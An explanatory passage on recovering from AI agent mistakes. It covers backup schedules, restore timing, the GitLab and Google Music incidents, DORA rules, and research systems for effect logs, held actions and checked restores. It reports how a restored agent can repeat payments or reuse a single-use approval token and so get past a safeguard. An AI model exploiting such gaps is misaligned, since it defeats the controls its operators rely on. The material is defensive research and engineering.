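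In Google's experience, people report or detect most data integrity problems and account hijackings within 60 days. On 6 February 2012, a new version of Google Music's deletion program began removing tracks that users had not deleted. Nobody noticed until a user complained on 6 March, by which time the program had removed about 600,000 audio references belonging to 21,000 users. Netflix's deletion system, described by InfoQ (2025), keeps a history that allows recovery within 30 days. With the same limit, Google Music's earliest deletions would have become unrecoverable on 7 March, the day an engineer found the first missing reference.

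Long retention doesn't require keeping every hourly snapshot. Hourly snapshots kept for 60 days would total 1,440 copies, while hourly snapshots kept for two days plus daily backups kept for 60 would total 108. The older copies are then a day apart instead of an hour, which matters little if staff use them only to repair damaged records.

Staff also need to know which copy is clean. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a snapshot can be technically consistent and still contain a document that failed its checks or a plan based on outdated assumptions. If the shop records which data checks each snapshot passed, staff can choose the newest good copy.

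### Where do 117 minutes go?

After the agent deletes the volume, the larger shop has to rebuild its database from the off-site copy:

| Step | Minutes | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice the deletion | 5 | Alarms that watch the data |
| They decide to restore and choose a moment | 10 | One person with authority to decide, and a record of the agent's actions |
| They copy back 2 TB at 500 MB a second | 67 | A snapshot that the storage system can switch to at once |
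| The database replays its log | 20 | More frequent base copies |
| Staff check the result | 15 | Checks written in advance |
| **Total** | **117** | |

An instant snapshot removes only the 67 minutes of copying. The remaining 50 minutes would meet a one-hour RTO, but only if the snapshot survives. If deleting the volume also removes its snapshots, recovery again takes 117 minutes. To meet the RTO from the off-site copy, the shop would need to copy the data in 10 minutes, nearly seven times as fast.

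People can delay recovery more than storage does. Railway restored PocketOS's data within 30 minutes of Railway's chief executive learning of the loss, but the outage lasted about two days. IT-Online's *Beware the gap between perceived AI readiness and DR capability* (2026) quotes Kim Larsen, head of security at the backup company Keepit, on the importance of knowing who is in charge of recovery and which systems to restore first.

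Faster recovery costs more, and NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* advises weighing that cost against the cost of the outage. If each minute offline costs the larger shop $300, an instant snapshot saves $20,100 per accident. The snapshot is therefore worth about $2,000 a year if there is one accident every ten years, and about $73,000 a year if agents cause one every 100 days.

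Frequent accidents also make a reasonable RTO inadequate. If an accident happens every 100 days and each causes a 50-minute outage, the shop is down for about three hours a year. Google notes that a promise of 99.99% uptime allows only about an hour of downtime a year. To meet that, the shop would have to recover from each accident in about 16 minutes, and faster copying alone cannot achieve that.

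### Design rules for agents

Taking a snapshot just before an agent runs a risky command can reduce the loss from an hour of work to a few seconds of work. IT Brew describes a product from the security company Rubrik that takes snapshots of systems its software already monitors and can reverse unwanted changes by agents. The software that passes on the agent's commands should trigger the snapshot, since the agent may not recognise a command as risky. The shop still needs hourly snapshots for dangerous commands that nobody anticipated.

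Taking a snapshot before every change would be excessive. An agent that makes 1,000 changes a day would produce 30,000 snapshots a month. If those changes belong to 40 tasks a day, one snapshot per task would produce 1,200 a month.

Limiting how fast an agent can change data limits the damage it can do before anybody notices:

maximum rate = number of rows staff can repair ÷ time to notice

If staff can repair 10,000 rows and take six hours to notice a problem, the agent should change no more than about 28 rows a minute. If they check hourly, the limit rises to about 167, but a legitimate price change across 100,000 products would still take ten hours. The shop could let a person approve such a job to run at full speed, with a snapshot before it and a data check afterwards. A limit on row changes would not stop a single command that deletes a whole volume.

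The longer a restore takes, the more important it is to pause the agents first. An agent that alters 200 rows a second would make another 1.34 million bad changes in the 112 minutes between detection and recovery if nobody paused it, and it might then start altering the restored database. Other agents could also make changes that the restore would erase. Google Music's engineers disabled their deletion program before measuring the damage, but they could not leave it off indefinitely because users' genuine deletion requests were waiting.

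Data that nobody can rebuild needs a stricter RPO:

| Data | Other source | Possible RPO |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | The shop's database | None needed |
| Product catalogue | Suppliers | 24 hours |
| Orders | Payment records, which may not list the items | 1 minute |
| Customers' photographs and messages | None | As close to zero as the shop can afford |

Google Music's recovery of deleted tracks shows why the source of the restored data matters. Its tape backups contained 436,223 of the lost tracks, but the deletion program had removed about 161,000 others before Google backed them up. Most of those were shop-bought or promotional tracks that Google could replace from its store. Users had uploaded the rest, so Google had to ask their devices to send the files again, which took more than a week. A business could reduce this risk by preventing agents from permanently deleting any record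 that hasn't been backed up.

### How GitLab lost six hours of data

GitLab discovered during a 2017 outage that most of its recovery methods did not work. No AI agent was involved. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), an engineer trying to repair a replica deleted files from the main database server by mistake. The engineer stopped the command a second or two after noticing the mistake, but it had already removed about 300 GB.

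| Copy | Condition |
|---|---|
| Replica | Engineers had already wiped it in order to rebuild it |
| Daily database export | The storage area was empty |
| Cloud disk snapshots | GitLab had not turned them on for its database servers |
| Daily snapshot for the staging system | Almost 24 hours old |
| Manual snapshot for the staging system | About six hours old |

The export had failed because GitLab was running a version of the backup program that did not match its database. The program emailed warnings, but the receiving server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication. An engineer had made the six-hour-old snapshot for an unrelated test. Restoring from it lost less data than restoring from a working daily export might have.

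Copying that snapshot's data back took around 18 hours because the staging system used cheap disks limited to about 60 megabits a second. At that speed, the larger shop's 2 TB would take about 74 hours. GitLab permanently lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

Staff also had to repair the restored data. The staging copy lacked customers' webhooks, which are automatic messages to other systems, so engineers recovered them from a separate copy. They moved every sequence of record numbers forward by 100,000 so that new records could not reuse numbers issued during the lost hours. A business with agents should also skip numbers after a restore, because an agent's notes may still refer to a lost order whose number could otherwise be given to a new one.

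A restore drill would probably have exposed the empty storage area and the slow disks. GitLab had not tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so. Afterwards it began taking hourly snapshots, and it planned to run automated restore tests and name an owner for data durability.

### How often do restores miss their targets?

Recent surveys suggest that many businesses are more confident in their ability to recover than their tests justify, though most of the figures come from companies that sell recovery products. In Arcserve's *Original Research Reveals 7 Data Resilience Priorities Every IT Leader Needs* (2026), 65% of more than 200 IT professionals said their organisation could recover from ransomware within 48 hours, but only 35% had met their RPO and RTO in tests. The rest may include organisations that have never run a test. Dell's *Resilience Debt* reports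 that 57% of organisations recovered less effectively than planned in their latest incident or drill.

Many recoveries are only partial. According to Compare the Cloud, 90% of respondents to a 2026 Veeam survey were confident of recovering from a cyber incident, but only 28% of ransomware victims had restored all their data. Targets can also be wrong. In Veeam's *Data Trust and Resilience Report 2026* (2026), only 69% of respondents said their recovery-time objectives fully matched what the business needed.

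Keepit's survey asked specifically about agents, and IT-Online reports that 94% of respondents were confident that their recovery plans covered them, while 32% tested their plans monthly. But 52% also had doubts about this coverage, which is hard to reconcile with the 94%. The answers probably depended on the wording of the questions.

Public reports from users are more direct evidence, though biased. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, examined 38 coding agents and other agent systems and found 128 reports of people using a recovery mechanism in real work. The mechanism fully recovered the work in 19 cases, partly recovered it in 54 and failed in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10. Rollback fully succeeded in only one of 15 reports. In one case, a user reversed an agent's bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted changes. In another, the undo feature reversed the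 main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents.

Hapuarachchi warns against treating these numbers as a failure rate. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users came from GitHub issues, which people usually file when something breaks. AI agents also did the initial coding of the reports, though Hapuarachchi checked every final label. Logs had the best record because people could use them to find and repair the damage. Of the 25 reports involving logs, seven described full recoveries and none described outright failures.

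### What should a restore drill measure?

Google recommends automating complete restore tests and running them continuously, with an alarm if they stop reporting success. Frequent tests matter because a backup can break soon after passing one. If only tests reveal the fault, it goes undiscovered for an average of six months with yearly tests and about two weeks with monthly tests.

Recovery drills should cover more than restoring a single file. Euro Security's *2026 Annual Data Report on SaaS Data Recovery* (2026), which describes data from Keepit's backup service, calls such restores an early stage of readiness for a large incident. A full drill should also include logging in, because staff may be unable to reach the backups if the systems that manage users' identities fail. Quest Software (2026) surveyed 650 IT and security leaders about recovering these systems and found that 24% never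 tested their plans.

In their backup experiment, Chen and colleagues separately recorded whether a backup was available, whether it restored the files exactly, whether the system passed an independent health check, how much recent work was lost and how long the restore took. The larger shop could use the same measures. It should also measure how long staff take to notice the damage and choose a restore point, because a drill that starts at the copying stage leaves out 15 of the 117 minutes.

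*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory, finds that researchers often propose rollback mechanisms for agents but almost never measure how well those mechanisms recover. It recommends injecting corrupted data, half-finished writes and attempts to use expired permissions, then comparing the recovery with a stated objective. The shop's staff could let an agent damage a copy of the database without telling the recovery team when the damage began.

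Practice makes recovery-time estimates more reliable but doesn't prevent every surprise. Google had rehearsed similar restores many times before Gmail lost data in 2011, and it finished that restore within several hours of its initial estimate. The Google Music restore took longer than the planned two days, even though staff had tested one of the tools in a drill weeks earlier. A contractor had left 1,862 tapes out of the first delivery, and 17 tapes were faulty.

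### What do regulators require?

In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies published non-binding guidance on adopting AI agents. TinyFish quotes its advice to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has bound financial firms since 17 January 2025, according to FAST LTA's *DORA* (2026). Firms must set their own RTO and RPO for each function, taking into account how important it is and how a failure could affect the market. The rule is stricter for central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial trades. Their plans must allow them to recover every transaction at the time of the disruption, which amounts to an RPO of zero.

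DORA also requires firms to test their backup and restore procedures periodically. When firms restore data using their own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the source. Firms must also check the data's integrity after restoring it, so a bank could not skip the 15 minutes of checks to meet its RTO. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which sets more detailed rules, requires firms to include recovery objectives in their records of technology assets.

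Firms must test their recovery plans at least once a year, and again after substantive changes to systems that support critical or important functions. The recovery articles do not mention AI agents, but giving an agent write access to a bank's payment database could reasonably count as such a change. If so, the bank should run a restore drill before the agent starts work, even if the bank passed its yearly test a month earlier.

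## What can a rollback not undo, and what can be done about it?

Suppose the bicycle shop's agent has to pay a supplier $500. It creates a reference number, sends the payment and requests a receipt from the supplier's website. The website returns a garbled reply, and the agent crashes. The software that runs the agent restores it to a checkpoint from just before the payment. The agent now has no record of having paid, so it creates another reference number and pays again. The supplier has now received $1,000, and both payments look normal in the bank's records.

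The restore worked as designed. A rollback restores only the state inside its recovery boundary and leaves everything else as it is. Here the boundary included the agent's memory but not the bank account. Results outside the boundary, such as payments and emails, are called external effects.

### Why doesn't the bank notice the duplicate?

Programs that send payments usually give each payment an identifier. If a program gets no reply, it sends the same request again with the same identifier, and the bank returns the original result instead of paying twice. This works because an ordinary program saves the identifier or calculates it the same way every time.

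A restored agent writes the request again from scratch. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar $500 payment and explains that a model's output can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because of rounding differences in the processors. Calculating the identifier from the text of the request doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent may word its second request differently, so the two identifiers may not match (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*).

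Zheng and colleagues tested this by running Claude Code with Qwen3-32B against simulated outside services, including a bank that rejected repeated identifiers. All ten runs with a restore duplicated the action, and none of the ten without one did. Ten runs with one model can't establish a general rate, but the result is unsurprising because the agent generated identifiers of a kind designed to be different each time.

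The shop can avoid this duplicate by having ordinary software choose the number. If every payment for invoice 812 carries the number 812, the agent's wording makes no difference. The bank still has to check for repeated numbers, and the agent must have no other way to pay. Invoices paid in instalments would need a different number for each instalment.

A restore can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager gives the agent a single-use digital token to delete one customer's records. The agent deletes them, and a restore then returns the agent to the point just after it received the token. If the deletion service checks only that the token is genuine, the agent can use it again, perhaps for a different customer. In the same study, both attempts to reuse a token succeeded when the service made only this check. When the service kept its own list of used tokens,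 it rejected every attempt.

Zheng and colleagues also collected problem reports from users of 12 agent products and toolkits. Users described emails sent twice, repeated charges after a retry, and a tool that ran again after somebody approved it. None of the 12 ensures that a tool call takes effect exactly once. Like the user reports described earlier, these reports don't show how often the problem occurs.

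### What does each kind of rollback restore?

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems that save and restore agents and found three kinds of recovery boundary:

| Recovery boundary | What a rollback restores | Examples | What it leaves as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | The agent's conversation, progress and saved results | LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents | Project files, running programs and outside services |
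| Workspace | The project's files, sometimes with part of the conversation | Hermes Agent; Cline, a coding agent | Running programs, files elsewhere and outside services |
| Whole machine | Files, memory and running programs | E2B | Anything outside the machine |

DeltaBox, the fast sandbox described earlier, belongs with E2B in the last row. A wider boundary restores more, but even restoring the whole machine would not have returned the shop's $500.

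To find out what goes wrong after a restore, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks from two public test collections on five of these systems, 1,735 runs in all. They restored each run to a randomly chosen checkpoint and looked for five types of failure. A run could have more than one type.

| Failure | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete state | The agent's notes say it has checked a settings file, but the file has gone back to an unchecked version because the checkpoint did not include it | 67.2% |
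| Inconsistent checkpoint | The checkpoint includes both the conversation and the files, but the conversation is from after a repair and the files are from before it | 28.2% |
| Outdated facts about the outside world | The agent's restored mailing list includes somebody who has since left the company | 11.4% |
| Divergent replay | The agent repeats a test that picks cases at random, and this time it misses a fault | 67.7% |
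| Unrecorded external effect | The agent creates an access key, loses its record of the key and creates another, leaving the first one active | 2.3% |

These rates measure hazards rather than accidents, because a run counted as a failure if the restore affected something that could change the task's outcome, whether or not any damage followed. E2B had no failures of the first two types because it saves files and memory together. But about half of its runs still diverged when the agent repeated its steps, because the model can produce a different action even when the machine has been fully restored.

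The 2.3% figure for unrecorded external effects is low mainly because most tasks involved local files, databases or a simulated household, and few made lasting changes through outside services. An agent that pays suppliers and emails customers all day would have many more chances to fail in this way. A manual check found that the automated analysis also missed about a tenth of these effects, but that barely changes the figure.

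In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues tested 96 tasks with external effects, involving payments, messages, and creating or changing online resources. They interrupted each task between the action and the agent's record of it. When the agent acted first and recorded the action afterwards, recovery failed in 90 tasks, typically by repeating the action. Recording the action first led to 93 failures, typically because recovery skipped an action that had never happened. Real crashes rarely come at exactly that moment, so these figures don't measure how often accidents happen. They show that changing the order of the two steps can't solve the problem, and that the agent's software needs some help from the service it calls.

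Outdated facts are easier to prevent. Across the 1,735 runs, the agents' saved state contained 1,357 phrases whose meaning depended on the circumstances, including 222 uses of "now". If the shop's agent saves the note "the sale ends two hours from now" and somebody restores it the next morning, the agent will work out the wrong time. A note with the date and time would still be correct.

### Will a restored agent make the same mistake again?

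A restore can remove the effects of a mistake but leave its cause. *undo & selective replay*, lecture notes from a University of Washington computer science course, distinguishes temporary faults, such as a hardware error, from faults that happen every time. Restoring and repeating the work can fix a temporary fault, but if the fault happens every time, somebody has to change the program, its input or its environment first.

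Agents' mistakes often come from a bad plan, which remains after a restore. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to assess the records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 35, the model judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the first error would have been enough. In 56, it attributed the failure to the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would probably have repeated the error after a restore. Nobody reran the tasks to test these judgements. The runs also contain almost no external effects, so they can't show how well agents recover from errors such as a wrong payment.

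Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to deal with this in *AgentRewind* by giving the restored agent a summary of its failed attempt. When an agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint. The system restores the agent's conversation and project files to that moment, then adds the summary, which might list ideas that turned out to be wrong. With each of two OpenAI models, agents using this system completed more tasks across 82 engineering assignments than agents that carried on from where they were or started again with notes.

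AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. It avoids repeating those made before the chosen checkpoint by taking their results from a log. But it can't reverse a payment made after the checkpoint, and the agent may pay again on its next attempt unless the summary mentions the first one.

### Rewind, repair and replay

Rolling back can also remove good work. When the shop returned to its 14:00 snapshot, it lost 40 minutes of orders. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, designed a way to recover such work after a mistake by the people running an email server. It has three steps:

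1. Rewind: staff return the whole server, including its operating system, to a snapshot from before the mistake.
2. Repair: they fix whatever went wrong, with no restriction on what they may change.
3. Replay: the system repeats the requests that users have made since the snapshot, this time on the repaired server.

The system has to record what users asked for, not what the server did in response. In the earlier example, the agent changed the shop's tax rate and the website wrote a wrong total into every order. PostgreSQL's log contains those wrong totals, so replaying it would bring them back. A log of requests contains only entries such as "buy one helmet". If staff restore the old tax rate and replay the requests, the website calculates the right totals, and no orders are lost.

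To make this possible, Brown and Patterson put a small program between the users and the server. It records each request before the server handles it, so a badly configured server can't damage the record. The method suits services whose users make a limited set of well-defined requests, such as delivering or deleting an email.

Replay can change things people have already seen. At the shop, customers have paid the wrong tax, and correcting their orders doesn't correct the charges on their cards. The email system compares what each user originally saw with what the replay produces. If a message the user has read is now missing or different, the system puts an explanation in the user's mailbox.

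Users may also have acted on the wrong information. If a customer cancelled an order because the tax made it too expensive, the software can't determine whether the replay should cancel it again at the lower price. In such cases, the email system holds back later actions that would destroy data, such as deletions, and lets the user decide.

The overhead was reasonable even in 2003. In a test with 10,000 simulated users at peak load, the recording program added about half a second to a typical session of reading email. The log took up an estimated 0.45 GB per 1,000 users per day. Rewinding took nearly ten minutes with a method that staff could undo, or eight seconds with the storage system's own restore, which destroyed any later snapshots.

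Replay was slower. The system replayed 8.8 requests a second, and requests had originally arrived at up to 6.7 a second, so six hours of peak traffic would take more than four and a half hours to replay. Meanwhile, users could read their email but not change anything, and new messages were held. Most of the delay came from opening a new connection for every request, which better software could avoid. The tests measured speed and storage, and no real operators used the system to recover from real mistakes.

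An agent's own requests need different treatment during a replay. If the log contains the instruction "tidy the postcodes" and the system gives it to the model again, the agent may act differently the second time, as in the divergent replays that Wu and colleagues found. It is safer to record the exact commands the agent sent, remove the harmful ones, and replay the rest along with the customers' requests.

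### Undoing only the harmful changes

Selective undo reverses the harmful changes and leaves everything else in place, as in the earlier repair of the shop's postcodes. It becomes difficult when later work depends on the mistake. Suppose the shop has 3 helmets in stock and the agent wrongly changes the count to 30. Customers then buy 10, which leaves a count of 20. Putting the count back to 3 would ignore the sales. Subtracting the 27 that the agent added gives −7, which is accurate because the shop has sold seven helmets it doesn't have. Selective undo can correct the count, but somebody still has to order more helmets or refund the customers who are owed them.

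To find such cases, the software has to identify which changes depended on others, and the order of the changes doesn't show this. If it gets these dependencies wrong, an undo can remove too much. Zheng and colleagues list a complaint from users of the code editor Cursor that undoing one agent's work also reversed the work of unrelated agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents make changes at once, reversing one agent's work may require coordination with the others.

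Rubrik markets the product described earlier as a way to reverse agents' mistakes, but even a perfect version could not supply the seven helmets.

### Holding effects until the task is finished

The most reliable way to deal with an irreversible effect is to delay it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. The Atomix system makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them, but it holds the email and tells the agent that it is queued. If every booking succeeds, the system sends the email. If the flight fails, it deletes the email and cancels the other bookings.

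In a test with 1,000 emails, Atomix sent all 500 that it should have and none of the 500 that it should not. A second test made 30% of tool calls go wrong in a simulated shop's customer service. Agents using Atomix completed 57% of their tasks without leaving a mess, compared with 0–7% for most other methods. Restoring a checkpoint and repeating the work did about as well, at 53%, so Atomix's main advantage over checkpoints is that it holds back actions that cannot be undone.

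These results depend on three assumptions. Every action has to go through Atomix, so an agent with a second route to the email server could still send the message. Somebody has to classify each tool correctly, because Atomix will run a bank transfer immediately if it is labelled reversible. The software that coordinates the agents has to report correctly when earlier work on the same data has finished.

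Delay also doesn't suit every task. A payment that Atomix is holding can't produce a receipt, so an agent that needs the receipt for its next step can't continue. If a task ends with two held actions, the first may succeed and the second fail. Atomix reports this to staff but can't undo the first action.

Holding an action is useful only if something checks it before release. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes the agent's file changes in a separate copy and holds its messages and outside requests in an outbox. When the agent has finished, the system checks everything together against the owner's rules and the user's request. It then either applies the changes and sends what is in the outbox, or discards both.

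Cordon was tested on 45 tasks in which the agent would break a rule, often through a series of steps that each seemed harmless. Without protection, all 45 violations went through. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. This is strong evidence that checking the whole task, as Cordon does, catches more than checking each step, but only where the owner has written a rule that covers the harm. For example, a wrong but permitted payment to a regular supplier could still go through.

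### Refunds, cancellations and other compensating actions

If an effect has already happened, the shop may be able to offset it with a new action, such as a refund. This is a compensating action. It differs from an undo because the original event remains and often leaves something behind:

| Action by the agent | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Charges a customer twice | Refund one charge | The customer was short of money for a few days |
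| Books a courier for the wrong day | Cancel the booking | A cancellation fee |
| Emails a wrong delivery date | Send a correction | The customer may already have taken that day off work |
| Orders 500 tyres instead of 50 | Return 450 | The cost of postage, if the supplier accepts returns |

Companies seem to need such corrections often. Wu and colleagues cite a survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported lost revenue from agents' failures. Kore.ai, which sells software for agents, commissioned the survey.

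Database researchers proposed the saga, a systematic version of compensation, in 1987. It divides a long job into small steps and gives each one a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order, as STRATUS does when it undoes a repair.

Sagas normally require a programmer to plan the steps in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) therefore records every tool call in a log. When a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative, and finally compensates for everything the agent has done. To compensate, it calls the opposite of each tool used, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and takes details like the confirmation number from the log. The pairs of opposites can come from the agent's developer, the tool's description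 or an AI model's guess.

In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. The agent then had to cancel the first two. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC cancelled both in two of three runs. SagaLLM, which has a model plan the compensating actions in advance, did so in one, and an ordinary agent in none. With the more advanced GPT-5.4, every method failed all three times. Three runs are too few to rank the methods, but they suggest that a better model won't necessarily undo its earlier actions when a later one fails.

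Letting a model do the planning can also cause unnecessary compensating actions. When the researchers removed the limits on SagaLLM in another test, it kept making new plans and carried out about 34,000 of them. In a real business, each one could be a cancellation with a fee. The researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so its developers' own version might behave differently.

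If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is a serious weakness, because there is no tool for unsending an email, so RAC would treat sending one like checking a price. The rule is sensible for tools that only look up information, and an agent that stopped at every one of them would be useless. The shop should label each of its tools by hand, and have the agent stop before using any tool without a label.

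*POLAR* (2026) takes a finer approach by scoring how reversible each action is before the agent acts. A score would help the shop distinguish a courier booking with a $5 cancellation fee from one with a $200 fee.

Compensating actions also need controls because they can introduce new mistakes, such as an agent issuing the same refund twice. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents in which any compensation is a separate action that needs its own permission. The system records what an agent has done outside it but does not try to reverse those actions automatically.

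### Keeping a record that survives the rollback

The duplicate payment at the beginning happened because the restore erased the agent's only record of having paid. The shop can keep that record, called an effect log, outside the recovery boundary. For invoice 812, it would work like this:

1. Before the payment, the software writes "about to pay invoice 812, $500, payment number 812" in the log.
2. It sends the payment.
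3. When the bank replies, it adds the result.
4. After any restore, it looks for entries without a result and asks the bank what happened to them.

If the bank has payment 812, the software records the result and doesn't pay again. If the bank has no such payment and none is on its way, the software can safely send it. This handles the interruption that caused nearly all of the 96 tasks described earlier to fail, but only if the bank lets customers look up a payment by number or recognises a repeated one. With a service that does neither, such as a supplier who takes orders by email, somebody has to phone and ask.

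Zheng and colleagues propose a version that needs no fixed payment numbers. After a restore, a second AI model would compare each new request with the log, ignoring details that naturally change, such as the time. If the request matched an earlier one, the agent would receive the original reply, and nothing would happen at the bank. If the recipient or amount differed, the system would block the request until somebody confirmed that the agent was meant to do something new. The system would also warn the agent about approvals the agent had already used.

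They have not built this system, so nobody knows how often the second model would be wrong, but it could easily make two kinds of mistake. If the shop owes the same supplier $500 for each of two deliveries, the second payment would look like a repeat of the first. If the agent described a single delivery in two ways, a duplicate might look like a new payment. Invoice numbers distinguish new payments from duplicates without a model.

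An effect log also helps staff after a different kind of mistake, because it lists everything a rollback will leave behind. *Always-On Agents* argues that external commitments must remain traceable to whatever in the agent's stored state authorised them. If the agent saved a wrong price list and used it in 60 quotations, such a log would let the shop find those 60 customers.

### Checking a restore before it happens

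A log shows what an agent has done, but somebody still has to work out whether it is safe to roll back. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for answering this by formal checking, which examines every possible continuation against exact rules.

In one example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval, chooses a supplier and authorises the payment. It then returns to the checkpoint to compare another supplier. Its memory now contains neither the approval nor the payment, so it might ask for approval again or buy a second laptop.

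Before allowing a restore, the checker uses the record of what has already happened to list every way the task could still finish. It removes any that would break a rule, such as by paying both suppliers, or that could later make a required result impossible. The agent may continue within the remaining ways. If there are none, the checker refuses the restore and gives a proof that no safe way exists.

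The checker can reject a combination of two plans that are each safe alone. Suppose a company's rules allow it to release software after an approval or, in an emergency, to release it first and file a report afterwards. A combined plan has to keep both options open. Releasing the software without approval rules out the normal procedure, and forbidding such a release rules out the emergency one. The checker therefore rejects the combination, though a person reviewing each plan separately might have accepted it.

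Zheng and colleagues proved central parts of the method in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and ran tests on tasks with up to 128 possible results. The proofs are reliable if their assumptions hold, but those assumptions are demanding. Every tool call must pass through a trusted program, the agent must be unable to change the record, and the record must show which calls refer to the same real action. Without that link, the checker can't determine whether a second "approve purchase 42" is a repeat or a new request, which may change the correct answer.

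The owner also has to write exact rules for what the agent may do. That is realistic for a purchase with three or four steps, but much harder for an instruction such as "keep customers happy". The checker deals only with what the agent does next, so it can stop a second payment but can't recover the first.

### When should a person approve the action?

A person can be the final check before an irreversible action. Approval works best when the system holds all payments, messages and other effects until the task is finished, because the person can then review the whole task instead of approving each step without knowing where it leads.

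There is little direct evidence on how many mistakes people would catch. Wang and colleagues judged that human review could have reached the error in 31 of their 95 failed runs, and that an independent reviewer that reads the evidence the agent ignored could have reached it in 70. Nobody tested either kind of review on the runs, so the figures suggest only that a person who sees a short summary of the agent's request may miss a lot. In 68 of the runs, something in the agents' own records contradicted the error before the task failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven of those. An approval screen should therefore show that kind of evidence, such as the invoice and any recent payments to the same supplier in the case of the supplier's payment.

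A restore can also cause an approval to be used twice. Wu and colleagues showed that one approval could lead to two payments in LangGraph. LangGraph had saved the manager's approval, but it saves progress only when a step has finished, and the payment was in the same step as the request for a receipt. When the receipt failed, the agent went back to the approved state and paid again, though the manager had approved only one payment. To prevent this, the payment service has to tie each approval to one payment and mark it as used in a record that the agent's rollback can't change.

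A manager who has to approve 200 order confirmations a day will also soon stop reading them. The shop could let the agent send confirmations from a fixed template without approval, and require approval only for new recipients, large payments and messages to many customers at once.

### Secrets and physical effects

Some effects have no useful compensating action. Cordon's developers describe an agent investigating an outage. It reads a log that happens to contain a secret access key, writes a summary and prepares a message for the staff chat. Each step is a normal part of the job, but together they would reveal the key to everyone in the chat.

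Deleting the message afterwards doesn't make readers forget it or remove any copies they have made. The shop can replace the key so that the old one stops working, but somebody may already have used it. If the message contained customers' home addresses, the shop can't replace them or make them private again, but it can tell the customers what happened, which may help them protect themselves.

A filter that searches outgoing messages for the exact key could miss it if the agent encoded or reworded it. Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, therefore tracks where information came from. If the agent wrote its summary from a log that contained the key, Cordon treats the summary as sensitive even if the key no longer appears in it. Cordon can stop the message only while it is still in the outbox.

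Mohammadi and colleagues put physical effects in the same class as emails and bank transfers, which Atomix holds until the end of a task. If the shop's agent sends the wrong measurements to a machine that cuts bicycle frames, staff can restore the correct measurements in seconds, but the metal is already cut. The shop can buy more metal. But if the agent orders the wrong brakes and a mechanic fits them, a customer could be hurt before anyone notices. A refund would not undo the injury, so somebody has to check the brakes before the bicycle leaves the workshop.
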